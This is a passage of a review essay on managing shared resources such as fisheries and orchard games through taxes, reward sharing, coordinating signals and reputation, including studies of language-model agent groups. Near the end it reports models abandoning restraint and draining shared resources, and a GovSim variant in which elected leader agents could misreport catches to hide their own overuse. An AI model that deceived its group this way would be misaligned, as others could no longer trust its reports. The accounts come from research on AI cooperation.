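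Danassis and colleagues reply that governments already have ways to apply a computed price, such as taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price, or buying and selling from reserves. However, the size of the intervention is a problem. Their equally weighted planner set average prices that differed from market prices by 170 to 437 per cent, depending on the fish. Adding a penalty for large differences reduced the difference to 17 to 20 per cent, but they do not report in the main text how much of the improvement in the stock remained.

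A planner that learns needs less prior knowledge but more data. The price-setting planner coped well with imprecise information about people. When it received buyers' valuations in only ten steps, the harvesters' loss relative to market prices grew from 7.4 to 9.7 per cent and the buyers' from 7.0 to 11.5 per cent, while the stock improved further. Random errors in the harvesters' efforts also did little harm. In these tests, the planner still had exact stock levels, which are hard to obtain in a real fishery.

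A planner also needs somewhere to practise, because a learning system's early trials could ruin a real resource. Koster and colleagues best meet this need. Their virtual players accurately predicted how new groups of people would behave, even under the simple rule, which was absent from their training data. But all the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the prediction has been tested only in this game.

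A planner cannot learn from data whose welfare to pursue. In the fishery, a planner that served only the buyers cut the harvesters' revenue by 73 per cent, yet the stock was healthier than under market prices. Danassis and colleagues leave the designer to choose the weights on the planner's objectives. In the human experiments, players preferred to keep a different planner from the one that maximised total earnings.

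A planner that serves itself can also keep the resource healthy. If the planner in the token game maximized only its tax revenue, it would charge 9 cents per token and keep 288 cents. The players would put in 32 tokens, close to the group's optimum, and each would earn 4 cents, a quarter of what they earned without a planner.

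## Why an incentive must be fitted to the resource

A tax of 7.875 cents brings eight token players to the group's optimum, but it is correct for only one commons. This illustrates a criticism implied by Danassis and colleagues, that designers have to fit each incentive to its resource. The evidence for this criticism is much stronger for some designs than for others.

### A tax set for a richer commons

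Suppose the commons becomes poorer, so that X tokens return 15X − 0.25X² instead of 23X − 0.25X². The outside option still pays 5 cents, so each token in the commons now nets 10 − 0.25X. The group does best with 20 tokens, which earn 100 cents. Without an incentive, the players put in 35.6 tokens and earn about 40 cents.

If the planner leaves the tax at 7.875, a player stops adding tokens when

10 − 7.875 − 0.25X − 0.25xᵢ = 0.

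With eight equal players this becomes 2.125 = 2.25xᵢ. Each player puts in 0.94 tokens, about 7.6 in total, and the net return is about 61 cents including the tax revenue. The old tax is better than none, but it wastes almost two fifths of what the commons could yield. The correct tax is 0.25 × 17.5 = 4.375 cents. The old cap of 4.5 tokens per player has no effect, because selfish players now put in only 4.4 without it.

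If the first coefficient instead rises by the same amount, to 31, the best total is 52 tokens, which earn 676 cents. Under the old tax, the players put in 64.4 tokens and earn 637 cents, the same 39-cent loss as in the poorer commons. With a living stock, the two errors would differ because too high a tax only wastes some harvest, while too low a tax can end the harvest permanently.

A reward that gives full weight to the other players' payoffs does not need to be adjusted to the resource. Players with this reward stop at 36 tokens in the original commons and at 20 in the poorer one. Even a weight of 0.5 achieves 92 per cent of the best total in both. But with either weight, every player has to know what the other seven earn.

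The table shows what happens in the poorer commons if nobody changes the incentive.

| Incentive | Fixed in advance | Needed in every round | Total tokens | Net return (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.6 | 40 |
| Cap of 4.5 tokens per player | The cap | Each player's tokens | 35.6 | 40 |
| Tax of 7.875 per token | The rate | Each player's tokens | 7.6 | 61 |
| Charge per token of 0.25 times the others' tokens | The 0.25 | Each player's tokens and the total | 20 | 100 |
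| Full weight on others' payoffs | Nothing about the commons | Every player's payoff | 20 | 100 |

Designers can therefore build fewer facts about the resource into an incentive if someone observes more while it is running. The charge in the fourth row is a good compromise, since a tax collector counts the tokens anyway. It still depends on one fact about the commons, the rate at which crowding lowers returns. If that rate doubled to 0.5 in the original commons and the charge stayed the same, the group would get 92 per cent of the best total.

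### Shared reward on open and walled maps

Full reward sharing uses no information about the resource, so it should work on any map. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested it with sixteen agents on three maps of the apple game. On the open map, any agent can reach every patch. The walled map has apples in rooms that one agent can defend. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents are needed to defend it.

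Agents trained with each of three learning methods, once on their own reward and once on the group's average reward. The table gives the average return per agent in groups that had trained together, first for own reward and then for shared reward.

| Map | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1 → 51.2 | 16.2 → 64.0 | 16.3 → 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Walled | 50.6 → 16.8 | 52.9 → 27.6 | 99.4 → 26.1 | 0.3 |
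| Partnership | 19.5 → 20.1 | 19.0 → 39.5 | 21.1 → 45.3 | 0.2 |

With all three methods, sharing raised returns on the open map and lowered them on the walled map. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern across all three methods.

Leibo and colleagues argue that selfish agents succeed on the walled map because they can defend territory, as the lone agent with a beam did in the original Harvest game. The walls divide a difficult group problem into several easy single-agent problems.

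This doesn't explain why sharing did so badly there. Leibo and colleagues offer only the familiar explanation that shared reward blurs the learning signal and encourages free riding. The blurring is plausibly worse on the walled map. Agents moving randomly collect 30 apples each on the open map but almost none on the walled one, so they have to discover how to get into the rooms, and under shared reward an agent that does so receives only a sixteenth of the benefit.

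The reversal did not recur in *SocialJax*, where Guo and colleagues found that sharing raised the mean return on their walled map from 71 to 338. Their selfish agents left fewer than two apples standing on average, so they had not learned to guard a room and conserve it. The two studies used different learning methods and map layouts, and the agents in the later one saw a simple grid of symbols instead of pixels. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so walls alone are not enough to predict whether sharing will help.

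### Unfamiliar partners

Leibo and colleagues also tested the trained agents alongside unfamiliar agents. On the open map, the unfamiliar agents harvested unsustainably and were quick to use the time-out beam. The returns below are for the tested agents only, in the order A3C, OPRE, V-MPO.

| Group on the open map | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen agents that trained together | 16.1, 16.2, 16.3 | 51.2, 64.0, 65.7 |
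| Fourteen of them and two strangers | 16.1, 16.1, 16.2 | 16.4, 23.7, 24.5 |
| Ten of them and six strangers | 16.7, 16.7, 15.9 | 5.5, 10.4, 13.4 |

Two greedy strangers removed most of the advantage of sharing, and six made it a disadvantage. Selfish agents had little to lose because they were already stripping the orchard. On the walled map, selfish agents did well alongside strangers because a guarded entrance keeps out strangers as well. Those trained with V-MPO earned 99.4 among themselves and 91.4 alongside six strangers.

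On the partnership map, agents trained on shared reward did better than selfish ones with two of the three methods when placed with six greedy strangers. But when eight agents under test were placed with eight strangers that each guarded one entrance and harvested only their own side of a room, the selfish agents did better with all three methods.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more games and three training runs each. Agents trained on shared reward had the highest average scores in tests with unfamiliar partners on the open and partnership maps, but they did worse than selfish agents over the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well everywhere, a method would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances. Advantage Alignment adjusts that balance through experience, but its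 high score on the open map came from agents that guarded bushes.

A language model has also stopped restraining its harvest when grouped with other models. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play a harvesting game without any added incentive. Five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than teams of any other model, though never for a full trial. When one copy played with four other models, it wrote in its notes that the apples it left unpicked mostly went to others, and it stopped leaving them to regrow. The mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as teams of the other models. These results cover only three sampled sets of rules, but they agree with the token game, where one player's restraint mostly benefits the others.

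### How much sharing is enough

*SocialJax* reports the most systematic test of a coefficient. Guo and colleagues trained agents with five different weights on every other agent's reward, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (full sharing). The table gives mean returns.

| Weight | Harvest, open | Harvest, walled | Harvest, partnership | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 | 1,260 |
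| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 | 1,310 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 | 970 |

A weight of 0.25 nearly triples the return on the walled map but barely changes it on the open one. Guo and colleagues found that the smallest weight achieving at least 95 per cent of the best return was 1 on the open map, 0.75 on the other two Harvest maps and 0.5 in Cleanup. They attribute the difference between the Harvest maps to the walls, which make restraint easier.

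A weight of 0.75 gives at least 94 per cent of the best return on each of the three Harvest maps. Full sharing, the best choice for Harvest, gives only 54 per cent of the best return in Cleanup. Adjusting the weight therefore matters much less when moving between these maps than when moving from a shared harvest to a public good such as Cleanup. However, Cleanup results varied widely between runs, especially at weights of 0.5 and 0.75.

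The token game understates the danger of choosing too small a weight. A weight of 0.25 brings 61 per cent of the possible improvement over selfish play in the token game, but about 1 per cent on the open Harvest map. Each token withheld raises returns a little, whereas Harvest agents that are slightly less greedy may still take the last apple and lose the patch.

Guo and colleagues also varied the target angle in social value orientation. On all three Harvest maps, targets of 0°, 22.5° and 45° gave returns of about 70 to 80, and 67.5° gave 226 to 299. The jump came at the same angle on each map, so this setting also carries over fairly well between layouts. But the method has another constant, the strength of the preference, w, and they first searched for its best value using purely altruistic agents.

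Too much concern for others can also waste the resource. On the open map, agents with a target of 90° left about 38 apples standing on average and earned 255, while agents trained on the common reward left 24 and earned 420. The altruists harvested too little, like the token players under the old tax.

### Group size and training

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how group size affects Harvest by adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four selfish players did well in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. A designer who tested only a group of four might conclude that no incentive was needed.

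Group size also changes the effect of a fixed rule. Suppose each player in the token game keeps half of their net return and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, this amounts to full sharing, and they settle at the optimum. With eight, each player still puts in 7.2 tokens, and the group earns 64 per cent of the best total.

Willis and colleagues then looked for the least reward sharing that would let a group of seven agents recover after learning to over-harvest. They started with selfish agents and gradually reduced how much of its own reward each agent kept. The group recovered fully when each kept 29 per cent, equivalent to a weight of 0.4 on every other agent's reward. In Cleanup the figure was 25 per cent, or a weight of 0.5.

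These weights are well below the full weight that Guo and colleagues needed on their open map, possibly because Willis and colleagues trained their agents in stages, starting alone in the orchard. In the Willis study, agents that had so far learned to harvest only alone learned restraint with slightly less sharing than agents that had already learned to over-harvest. The right weight therefore depends on the learners as well as the resource.

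More sharing did not make up for poor learning. Even under full sharing, the seven agents together collected less than one agent had collected alone. All seven would have been better off if one had used the solo policy while the other six stayed idle.

Training can determine whether an incentive seems necessary. In a mushroom game that looks like a public-goods problem, Willis and colleagues found that sharing slightly lowered returns. Selfish agents also gain from eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because eating one makes more of that kind grow, but they learned this only when trained in stages. Guo and colleagues trained agents on a version of the same game and found that sharing raised the mean return from 232 to as much as 415. Sharing may have made up for something their selfish agents had failed to learn.

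### Reward scale, regrowth and punishment

Some constants depend on the units of reward. Social value orientation subtracts w times an angle from an agent's reward. If each apple were worth 10 points instead of 1, the reward would grow tenfold but the angle would stay the same, so w would have to grow tenfold to have the same effect. In inequity aversion, α and β could stay the same because the penalties grow with the payoffs. However, a fine of 50 points would cancel the reward from only five apples instead of 50.

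Agapiou and colleagues gave all their learners a component that adjusts for the size of rewards, which let them use the same learning settings in games with very different reward scales. They believe this component is the main reason their simplest method moved from last place to first. But it rescales the combined reward, so a penalty that is too small compared with the reward for an apple remains too small.

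Regrowth rates can change what even a fully cooperative group should do. In the patch of five apples in a plus sign, with one apple left and a discount factor of 0.99, sparing that apple is worth about 4 apples to the group at the original rates. The Melting Pot rates are lower, at 0.001 per step with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more.

At these rates, if the group spares the apple, its best plan is to wait until the patch has three apples and then harvest each new one. That plan is worth about 0.84 of an apple, so agents that share all their rewards should eat the last apple immediately. With a discount factor of 0.995, waiting is worth 3.3 apples, so they should spare it. Full sharing removes the conflict between agents, but the designer still has to choose a discount factor that suits how fast the resource regrows.

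An incentive's effect can also depend on whether agents can punish each other, as it did for the envy term of inequity aversion in Harvest. Lupu and Precup came closest to testing an incentive without punishment. When they disabled the beams, every group eventually stripped the orchard.

### Learning the incentive instead of setting it

A learning planner can find a new tax without knowing the formula for the commons. In the poorer token game, taxes of 0, 4, 8 and 12 cents give the group net returns of about 40, 99.6, 58 and 0, respectively, so a planner that tried all four would choose 4 cents and lose almost nothing. But it has to detect that the commons has changed and then repeat its trials.

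Finding the right amount of sharing can take a lot of training. Each run by Willis and colleagues had seven stages that added players and nine that increased the sharing, with 18 million steps per stage, or 288 million in total. Unlike a real fishery, the orchard also returned to full health at the start of every episode.

Designers also make important choices when incentives are learned. For example, Wang and colleagues chose how to select among reward networks, Yang and colleagues chose how much a payment counted against the giver, and Oin and colleagues chose which rules their planner imitated. The networks that Wang and colleagues evolved for Harvest and Cleanup differed, which suggests that evolution automatically fitted an incentive to each game but did not find one that suits both.

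### Tests on a changed resource

Most of this evidence comes from agents trained from scratch on each map or game. It shows whether the same constant works across maps or games, but not whether an incentive keeps working when the resource changes after agents have learned. Melting Pot does not test this either, because its agents train on the same map and rules used in the test, and only their partners are new.

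None of the experiments described here changes the regrowth rate while keeping a trained incentive fixed. Oin and colleagues came closest when they moved their trained planner to new networks, where it became less reliable. Willis and colleagues leave the effects of greater scarcity and of adding sanctions in the apple game to future work.

*OpenSocialJax* could provide such a test. Its orchards have apples of five colours and three stages of ripeness, and hidden rules determine how much each kind is worth and how fast it grows back. There are about 60 million possible sets of rules, and the most valuable apples are not necessarily the ones that regrow fastest. Over five trials with the same rules, the language models kept learning what the apples were worth, but every team still exhausted the orchard, so better knowledge of the resource alone did not produce restraint.

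Guo and colleagues say that training learning agents to adapt to these hidden rules is an open challenge. Researchers could test transfer directly by fitting an incentive on some of the orchards, using it unchanged on others, and comparing the results there with those of one group given a newly fitted incentive and another given none.

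## What harvesters must observe or tell each other

Designers need to know less about the resource in advance if somebody can observe more while the incentive operates. Danassis and colleagues object that incentive methods may depend on communication or on observing states and actions, and that commercial fisheries often cannot measure the stock or anyone's effort directly. How much this matters depends on whether harvesters need the information only while they learn or also afterwards.

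### Needs in training and in use

In the table, "training" means harvesters are still learning, and "use" means their policies are fixed. For taxes and planners, the central party does the observing.

| Design | Stock | Others' actions | Others' rewards | Others' policies or learning rule | Messages | Central party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on others' earnings | – | – | Training | – | – | – |
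| Difference rewards | Training, if it regrows | Training | – | – | – | – |
| Inequity aversion | – | – | Training | – | – | – |
| Influence reward | – | Training | – | – | – | – |
| Gifts and fines | – | Both | – | – | – | – |
| LIO | – | Both | – | Training | – | – |
| LOLA | – | Both | Training | Training | – | – |
| M-FOS and Shaper | – | Both | – | – | – | – |
| Advantage Alignment | – | Use, to reciprocate | Training | – | – | – |
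| Fixed tax | – | Both | – | – | – | Both |
| Learned planner | Both | Both | Training | – | – | Both |
| Reputation through gossip | Both, nearby | Both | – | – | Both | Training |
| Common signal | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The objection is weakest for reward terms. Inequity aversion requires running totals of everyone's rewards, but a designer who trains the agents in a simulator can read these directly. After training, the agents harvest using only their ordinary observations. The objection is stronger if boats have to keep learning at sea, because each boat then needs to know what the others earn.

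Agents in the experiments could have done without some of the information they were given. LOLA agents could infer each other's parameters from behaviour instead of accessing them directly, though the results were worse. M-FOS can work from a record of play instead of the other agent's policy. If every unit of catch is worth the same to everyone, observing a harvester's catch is as informative as observing its reward, at least until fines or gifts change that reward.

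Other requirements come from the method itself. An agent must be able to see restraint to reward it, and a catch must be recorded before anyone can tax it. The common signal has the fewest entries in the table, but it also requires all harvesters to see the same signal at the same time, in training and in use, which the table's columns do not cover.

### The fishery

Danassis and colleagues built their fishery to test learning with as little information as possible. In each period, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Let E be the total effort, s the current stock and S the level at which an unfished stock settles. The group's catch is

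H = E · s/(2S),

or the whole stock if this formula gives more than that. The factor s/(2S), called the catchability, is the catch per unit of effort. It falls as the stock falls, because scarce fish are harder to find. (It stays at 1 for stocks above 2S, which do not occur at the growth rates used.) The agents divide the catch in proportion to their efforts. With the catch taken out, the growth rule introduced earlier becomes

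next stock = (s − H) · e^(r(1 − (s − H)/S)).

Fish sell for 1 each and fishing costs nothing, so an agent that ignores the future always fishes at full effort.

With eight agents and a growth rate of r = 1, full effort by everyone gives E = 8, which removes a share 8/(2S) = 4/S of the stock. If S is 4 or less, this share is at least 1 and the fish are gone after one period.

For larger S, a share 1 − 4/S survives. When few fish remain, the survivors multiply by almost e, about 2.72, so a small stock recovers only if

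(1 − 4/S) · e > 1, or S > 4e/(e − 1) ≈ 6.33.

Above that level, the agents cannot wipe out the fish however hard they try.

Suppose S is 5, which lies between the two limits. At full effort, the agents take 80 per cent of the stock each period, and the remaining fifth grows back to at most 54 per cent of the previous level. Within 18 periods the stock falls below 0.0001, the level at which Danassis and colleagues end the episode, and the total catch is about 7.7. If every agent instead held its effort at 0.54, the stock would settle at about 3.8 and the group would catch 1.65 per period, or 826 over a full episode of 500 periods.

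### What an agent can learn from its own catch

Each agent sees only its own effort and catch from the previous period, not the stock or the other agents.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because an agent can estimate the stock from its own catch and effort. As long as the group does not exhaust the stock, an agent's catch is its effort times s/(2S), so dividing catch by effort gives the catchability. If an agent caught 0.2 with an effort of 0.5, the catchability was 0.4, so the stock was at 80 per cent of its unfished level. Real fisheries use catch per unit of effort in a similar way. The estimate is one period old, and an agent that did not fish gets no estimate.

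The bigger difficulty is that other agents' behaviour hides the effect of an agent's own. Suppose S = 5 and the stock is full. If one agent fishes at an effort of 0.5 and the other seven at a combined effort of 3, the next period opens with 4.61 units. If the agent had not fished, the period would have opened with 4.72, about 2 per cent more. But if the agent still fishes at 0.5 and the others raise their combined effort to 6 while exploring, the period opens with only 3.35, a fall of 27 per cent from 4.61. The agent's network has no memory beyond the last period, so it cannot track what the others have been doing.

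When agents choose independently, too many or too few may also fish at once. If four of eight agents should fish in each period and each flips its own coin, exactly four fish about 27 per cent of the time, and six or more fish about 14 per cent. When the stock is small, a single period of too many agents fishing during exploration can end the episode. Danassis and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that the probability of moving a policy in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

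### A signal with no meaning

To fix this, they show every agent the same number, which cycles through a fixed list such as 1 to 8. The cycle starts at a random point in each episode and carries no information about the fish. Agents can still choose different efforts for different numbers, as shepherds graze on particular days of the week. For comparison, they also tested a constant number. Agents with memory might do as well by counting periods, if they all start counting together.

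Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and repeated each setting eight times. The list had as many numbers as there were agents. They report that the signal raised welfare (the group's total revenue) by 258 per cent on average in groups of 8 to 64. It also widened by an average of 46 per cent the range of stock sizes at which the fish survived. Where the fish could not survive full effort, agents with the signal learned 13 per cent faster on average.

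The average gain comes mostly from a few settings in which the group without the signal caught almost nothing. Four of the 44 settings account for three quarters of it, and the median gain is about 19 per cent. In the most extreme case, eight agents without the signal caught 4.7 units before the fish ran out after 11 periods, while those with it caught 160 and lasted 491 periods. The signal did keep the fishery going much longer, but the gain of 3,306 per cent mainly reflects how little the first group caught. The gain can also be very large when the fish do not die out. In one setting with 64 agents, both groups lasted all 500 periods, but the signal still raised the total catch from 297 to 5,351 because the stock was so thin without it.

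The table gives total catches for eight agents. The last column is the catch over 500 periods if every agent held its effort at the best constant level.

| Unfished stock S | Without the signal | With the signal | Best constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 314 |
| 2.5 | 4.7 | 160 | 418 |
| 3.2 | 142 | 194 | 523 |
| 5.1 | 200 | 291 | 836 |
| 6.3 | 482 | 525 | 1,045 |
| 7.6 | 1,046 | 1,051 | 1,254 |

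In the two settings where S is about 2.5 and 5.1, groups with the signal caught a little over a third of what was possible. Larger groups did better where fish were plentiful. With 64 agents and the most productive stock tested, the signal raised the catch from 83 to 99 per cent of the best constant-effort level. In pairs of agents, the signal sometimes lowered the catch by 5 to 9 per cent.

The length of the list did not have to match the size of the group. For 32 agents, lists of 16 to 48 numbers raised welfare by 255 to 474 per cent on average over three stock sizes, and the longest list raised it most. This matters because the agents do not know how many others are fishing.

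The learning method may matter as much as the signal. When Danassis and colleagues replaced PPO with DDPG, another common method for continuous actions, no group learned to fish sustainably in any setting, with or without the signal. They suspect that PPO's limit on how far a policy can change in one update prevented catastrophic mistakes.

### Taking turns and resting

Agents used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished in every period at about 40 per cent effort. In groups of eight without the signal, 84 per cent of agents fished at moderate effort. With it, 61 per cent were nearly idle at any time and 30 per cent were close to full effort. Catches remained almost equal, with Gini coefficients below 0.08.

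Two agents with a list of three numbers took turns harvesting on the first two and both rested on the third. Danassis and colleagues suggest that this fallow period lets the stock recover, and note that it resembles the best plan they derived for a sole owner, which switches between full effort and none.

But neither turns nor rests are necessary in this fishery. Let w be the stock left after a harvest and F(w) the stock at the start of the next period. The total catch over an episode equals the starting stock, plus the growth F(w) − w in each period, minus the stock left at the end. At r = 1, growth is greatest when w is 0.43S, so the best plan leaves that amount after every harvest, which means steady, moderate fishing once the stock has settled. The switching rule does not determine how much to fish at that stock level, because a fish is worth as much left in the water as caught, so the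 quantity that decides between full effort and none is zero.

The signal therefore gives the group no information it needs to fish well. Danassis and colleagues note that the same network could learn a sustainable strategy without it. The signal helps agents learn, because those that concentrate their fishing on particular signal numbers face more predictable rivals.

### Correlated equilibrium

Danassis and colleagues took their idea from research on games in which players follow conventions about when each may use a resource. They describe the correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, as a closely related concept. A public or private signal suggests an action to each player, and the suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring its own while the others follow theirs. If player i hears suggestion a, then for every alternative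 b,

E[ uᵢ(a, others' actions) | a ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(b, others' actions) | a ].

Traffic lights are the usual example. A driver who sees red expects cross traffic and does better by stopping.

Suppose two boats share a fishing spot with room for one. A boat that fishes alone earns 4, one that stays away earns 0, and if both go, each loses 2. If they randomise independently, the equilibrium is for each to go with probability 2/3, and both earn 0 on average. If one goes on odd days and the other on even days, each averages 2. Neither gains by going on the other's day, since it would then lose 2 instead of earning 0.

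A shared harvest seldom has such a clear penalty for going at the wrong time. In the token game, suppose four players put in 9 tokens each on odd days and the other four do so on even days. The total is always 36, the group's optimum. But a player who is supposed to wait could put in 18 tokens and earn 81 cents net, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium. The game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium of 8 tokens each. A signal can help players settle on one of several stable outcomes, but it cannot make restraint stable in a single round.

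Agents are still tempted to overfish even though the fishery has a future. If eight agents hold the best constant effort at S = 5 and one switches to full effort, that agent earns about 62 per cent more in the long run, even after the stock has adjusted. The other seven each lose about 12 per cent. Agents have a similar temptation under turn-taking, since they can also fish during other agents' turns.

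It is unclear whether the learned conventions would last, because training ended early once a group had kept the fish alive for nearly the whole episode 200 times in a row and its rewards had become steady. In the original Harvest game, the resource stayed plentiful for about 900 episodes before the agents became skilled enough to deplete it. Stopping at the first stable period could therefore miss a later collapse.

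### A comparison still to be made

Nobody has shown that the signal does better than an incentive in this fishery. Danassis and colleagues compared learners that had the signal only with learners that lacked it, and did not test a reward term, gifts, fines or a learning-aware method. Their price-setting planner used the same growth rule, but with four stocks and a market of buyers, so its results are not comparable with the signal's.

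A useful experiment would give agents half the group's reward and half their own, with and without the signal. The mixed reward would reduce the 62 per cent temptation, which the signal does not remove, while the signal would help agents coordinate more directly than the reward does. Giving an agent landing records during training but nothing afterwards would show how much of the information problem arises when the trained agent is used.

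### Talk among people

People can often solve a commons problem by talking, even when nothing enforces what they say. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned about 21 per cent of the largest possible net return from the commons when they could not talk, and about 73 per cent when they could talk repeatedly between rounds. Talking did not change the payoffs, so the usual theory of selfish players predicts no improvement.

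Fines were a poor substitute for talking. Groups that could fine one another for a fee, but could not talk, reached 37 per cent, or only 9 per cent after subtracting the fees and fines. When players could talk once and chose to set up their own system of fines, they reached 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after those costs. These players had agreed on what counted as an offence and then needed few fines.

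*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) found a similar pattern in a setting much closer to Harvest. Participants moved around a screen in real time, collecting tokens that regrew at a rate that depended on how many other tokens were nearby. They were willing to pay to punish one another, but punishment did not raise the gross harvest unless they could also communicate.

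These results do not carry over directly to self-interested learners. People already share a language, make promises and dislike being caught breaking them. A reinforcement learner that starts from random behaviour has to learn what a message means before a promise can affect anyone's harvest.

### Talk among language models

Language models can already use language, so they allow a closer test of how discussion affects harvesting. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GovSim fishery and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Most groups of models exhausted the resource, and groups overused it more when the researchers removed the discussion between harvests.

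Later work in the same environment shows that discussion alone is not enough. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the discussion in every condition and changed only what the agents read about each other beforehand. They described each pair as friendly or hostile, trusting or distrustful, or open or closed to each other's proposals. They tested four models in groups of three and five, with up to 12 rounds of harvesting.

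In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave a better sustainability score than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, with confidence intervals that excluded zero; the other two were uncertain. But positive relations did not reliably give better scores than not mentioning relations. One model gained substantially in several arrangements, another stayed close to its original score, and two had both gains and losses. Telling agents that their relations were neutral also produced different results from not mentioning relations. The same communication channel can therefore lead to restraint or collapse, depending on how agents are primed to take each other's messages.

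Giving the group a reliable source of facts can also improve discussion. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Candidates propose a harvesting policy for each cycle, and the other agents vote, harvest privately and then discuss the result. After the harvest, only the leader sees how much each agent took and how much remains, and reports this to the group. Regrowth multiplies the remaining stock by a random factor between 1 and 3.

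Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent. A leader brings both an agreed plan and better information, so these gains cannot all be attributed to the election itself. The leader receives the true figures and also harvests. In a version that permitted deception, leaders could misreport the catch to hide their own overuse, though rival candidates could challenge them and the true figures became available in later cycles.

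### Gossip in Harvest

Gossip lets agents act on behaviour they did not see themselves. Wu added it to the ten independent Harvest learners described earlier, together with fixed rules for judging others:

- Eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view earns a bad mark, and standing next to one without eating it earns a good mark.
- If an observer can see no apples at all, everyone in view gets a bad mark.
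- Firing at an agent with a reputation of zero or better earns a bad mark. Firing at one with a negative reputation does not.

An observer combines a new mark σ, which is +1 or −1, with its previous opinion:

new opinion = α · old opinion + (1 − α) · σ.

Each agent then averages its opinion with those of all agents within a chosen distance. Wu compared no sharing, local sharing and sharing with everyone. An agent's reputation is the whole population's average opinion of it, smoothed over recent entries, and the agent learns from a reward that adds this reputation to its apples. Each agent sees another in yellow or red, depending on whether its own opinion of that agent is negative.

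All three versions brought the average return per agent above 110, compared with about 50 without reputation. Wider sharing gave higher and more consistent sustainability and slightly higher returns. But sharing with everyone lowered equality, and Wu suggests that agents with bad reputations were repeatedly timed out. Local sharing kept most of the gain in sustainability without lowering equality.

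The reputation term probably accounts for more of the gain than the gossip does. Returns more than doubled even when agents shared nothing. A perfect reputation is worth 1 point on every step, the same as an apple, and agents collected just over 110 apples in episodes lasting many hundreds of steps, so reputation could easily have made up more of their training reward than apples did.

Suppose α is 0.9, all opinions start at zero, and one agent sees a neighbour eat a last apple. That agent's opinion of the neighbour falls to −0.1, and the average over the nine possible observers is −0.011. If the agent shares its opinion with everyone, all nine hold an opinion of −0.011 and the average is the same. The penalty in the neighbour's reward therefore hardly depends on gossip, but nine agents now see the neighbour in red instead of one. This fits Wu's finding that wider sharing made agents more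 likely to aim the beam at those with bad reputations.

Although its messages are decentralised, the design also needs someone to collect every agent's opinions and calculate the average that enters the reward, even in the version without sharing. The designer has to know that last apples matter and build this into the judging rules. Wu assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully, but an agent that could lie would have a reason to get the others to aim their beams at a rival.

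### Agents that see only their own reward

Two recent studies put language models in a commons with no way to communicate. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that replenishes itself. Each copy was told to maintain its own service, and none could trade or see what the others had contributed or withdrawn.

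The agents preserved the reserve when their total demand was no higher than its maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three model families overdrew the reserve. Over the first 12 rounds, requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth rate, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest. The agents then had less electricity for themselves.

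Self-interest alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four users who each maximised only their own service, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, would sustain the reserve. The models behaved more like calculated users who cared less about later rounds. But the calculation uses the reserve's exact rules, so the models may have misjudged the regrowth or one another as well as undervalued the future.

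The agents in *OpenSocialJax* had more information. Guo and colleagues let each model see an 11-by-11 area around it, including what other agents there were doing, and keep notes from one trial to the next. The models could not send messages or see each other's scores.

Seeing others' actions helped agents provide the public good. In the river-cleaning game, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 noticed which tools their neighbours were using and chose complementary ones. Seeing only their own scores hindered cooperation. Agents earned points only for eating apples, so some credited a good trial to harvesting, overlooked the cleaning that had made it possible, and left the cleaning to others in later trials.

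Watching the others made agents in the orchard less restrained. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made their apples last longest in the second of five trials. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that saving apples did not benefit them because others took them, and the orchard emptied sooner. These agents had correctly identified the problem but had no way to propose a joint solution. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the same models would agree to leave the last apples alone if they could exchange messages.
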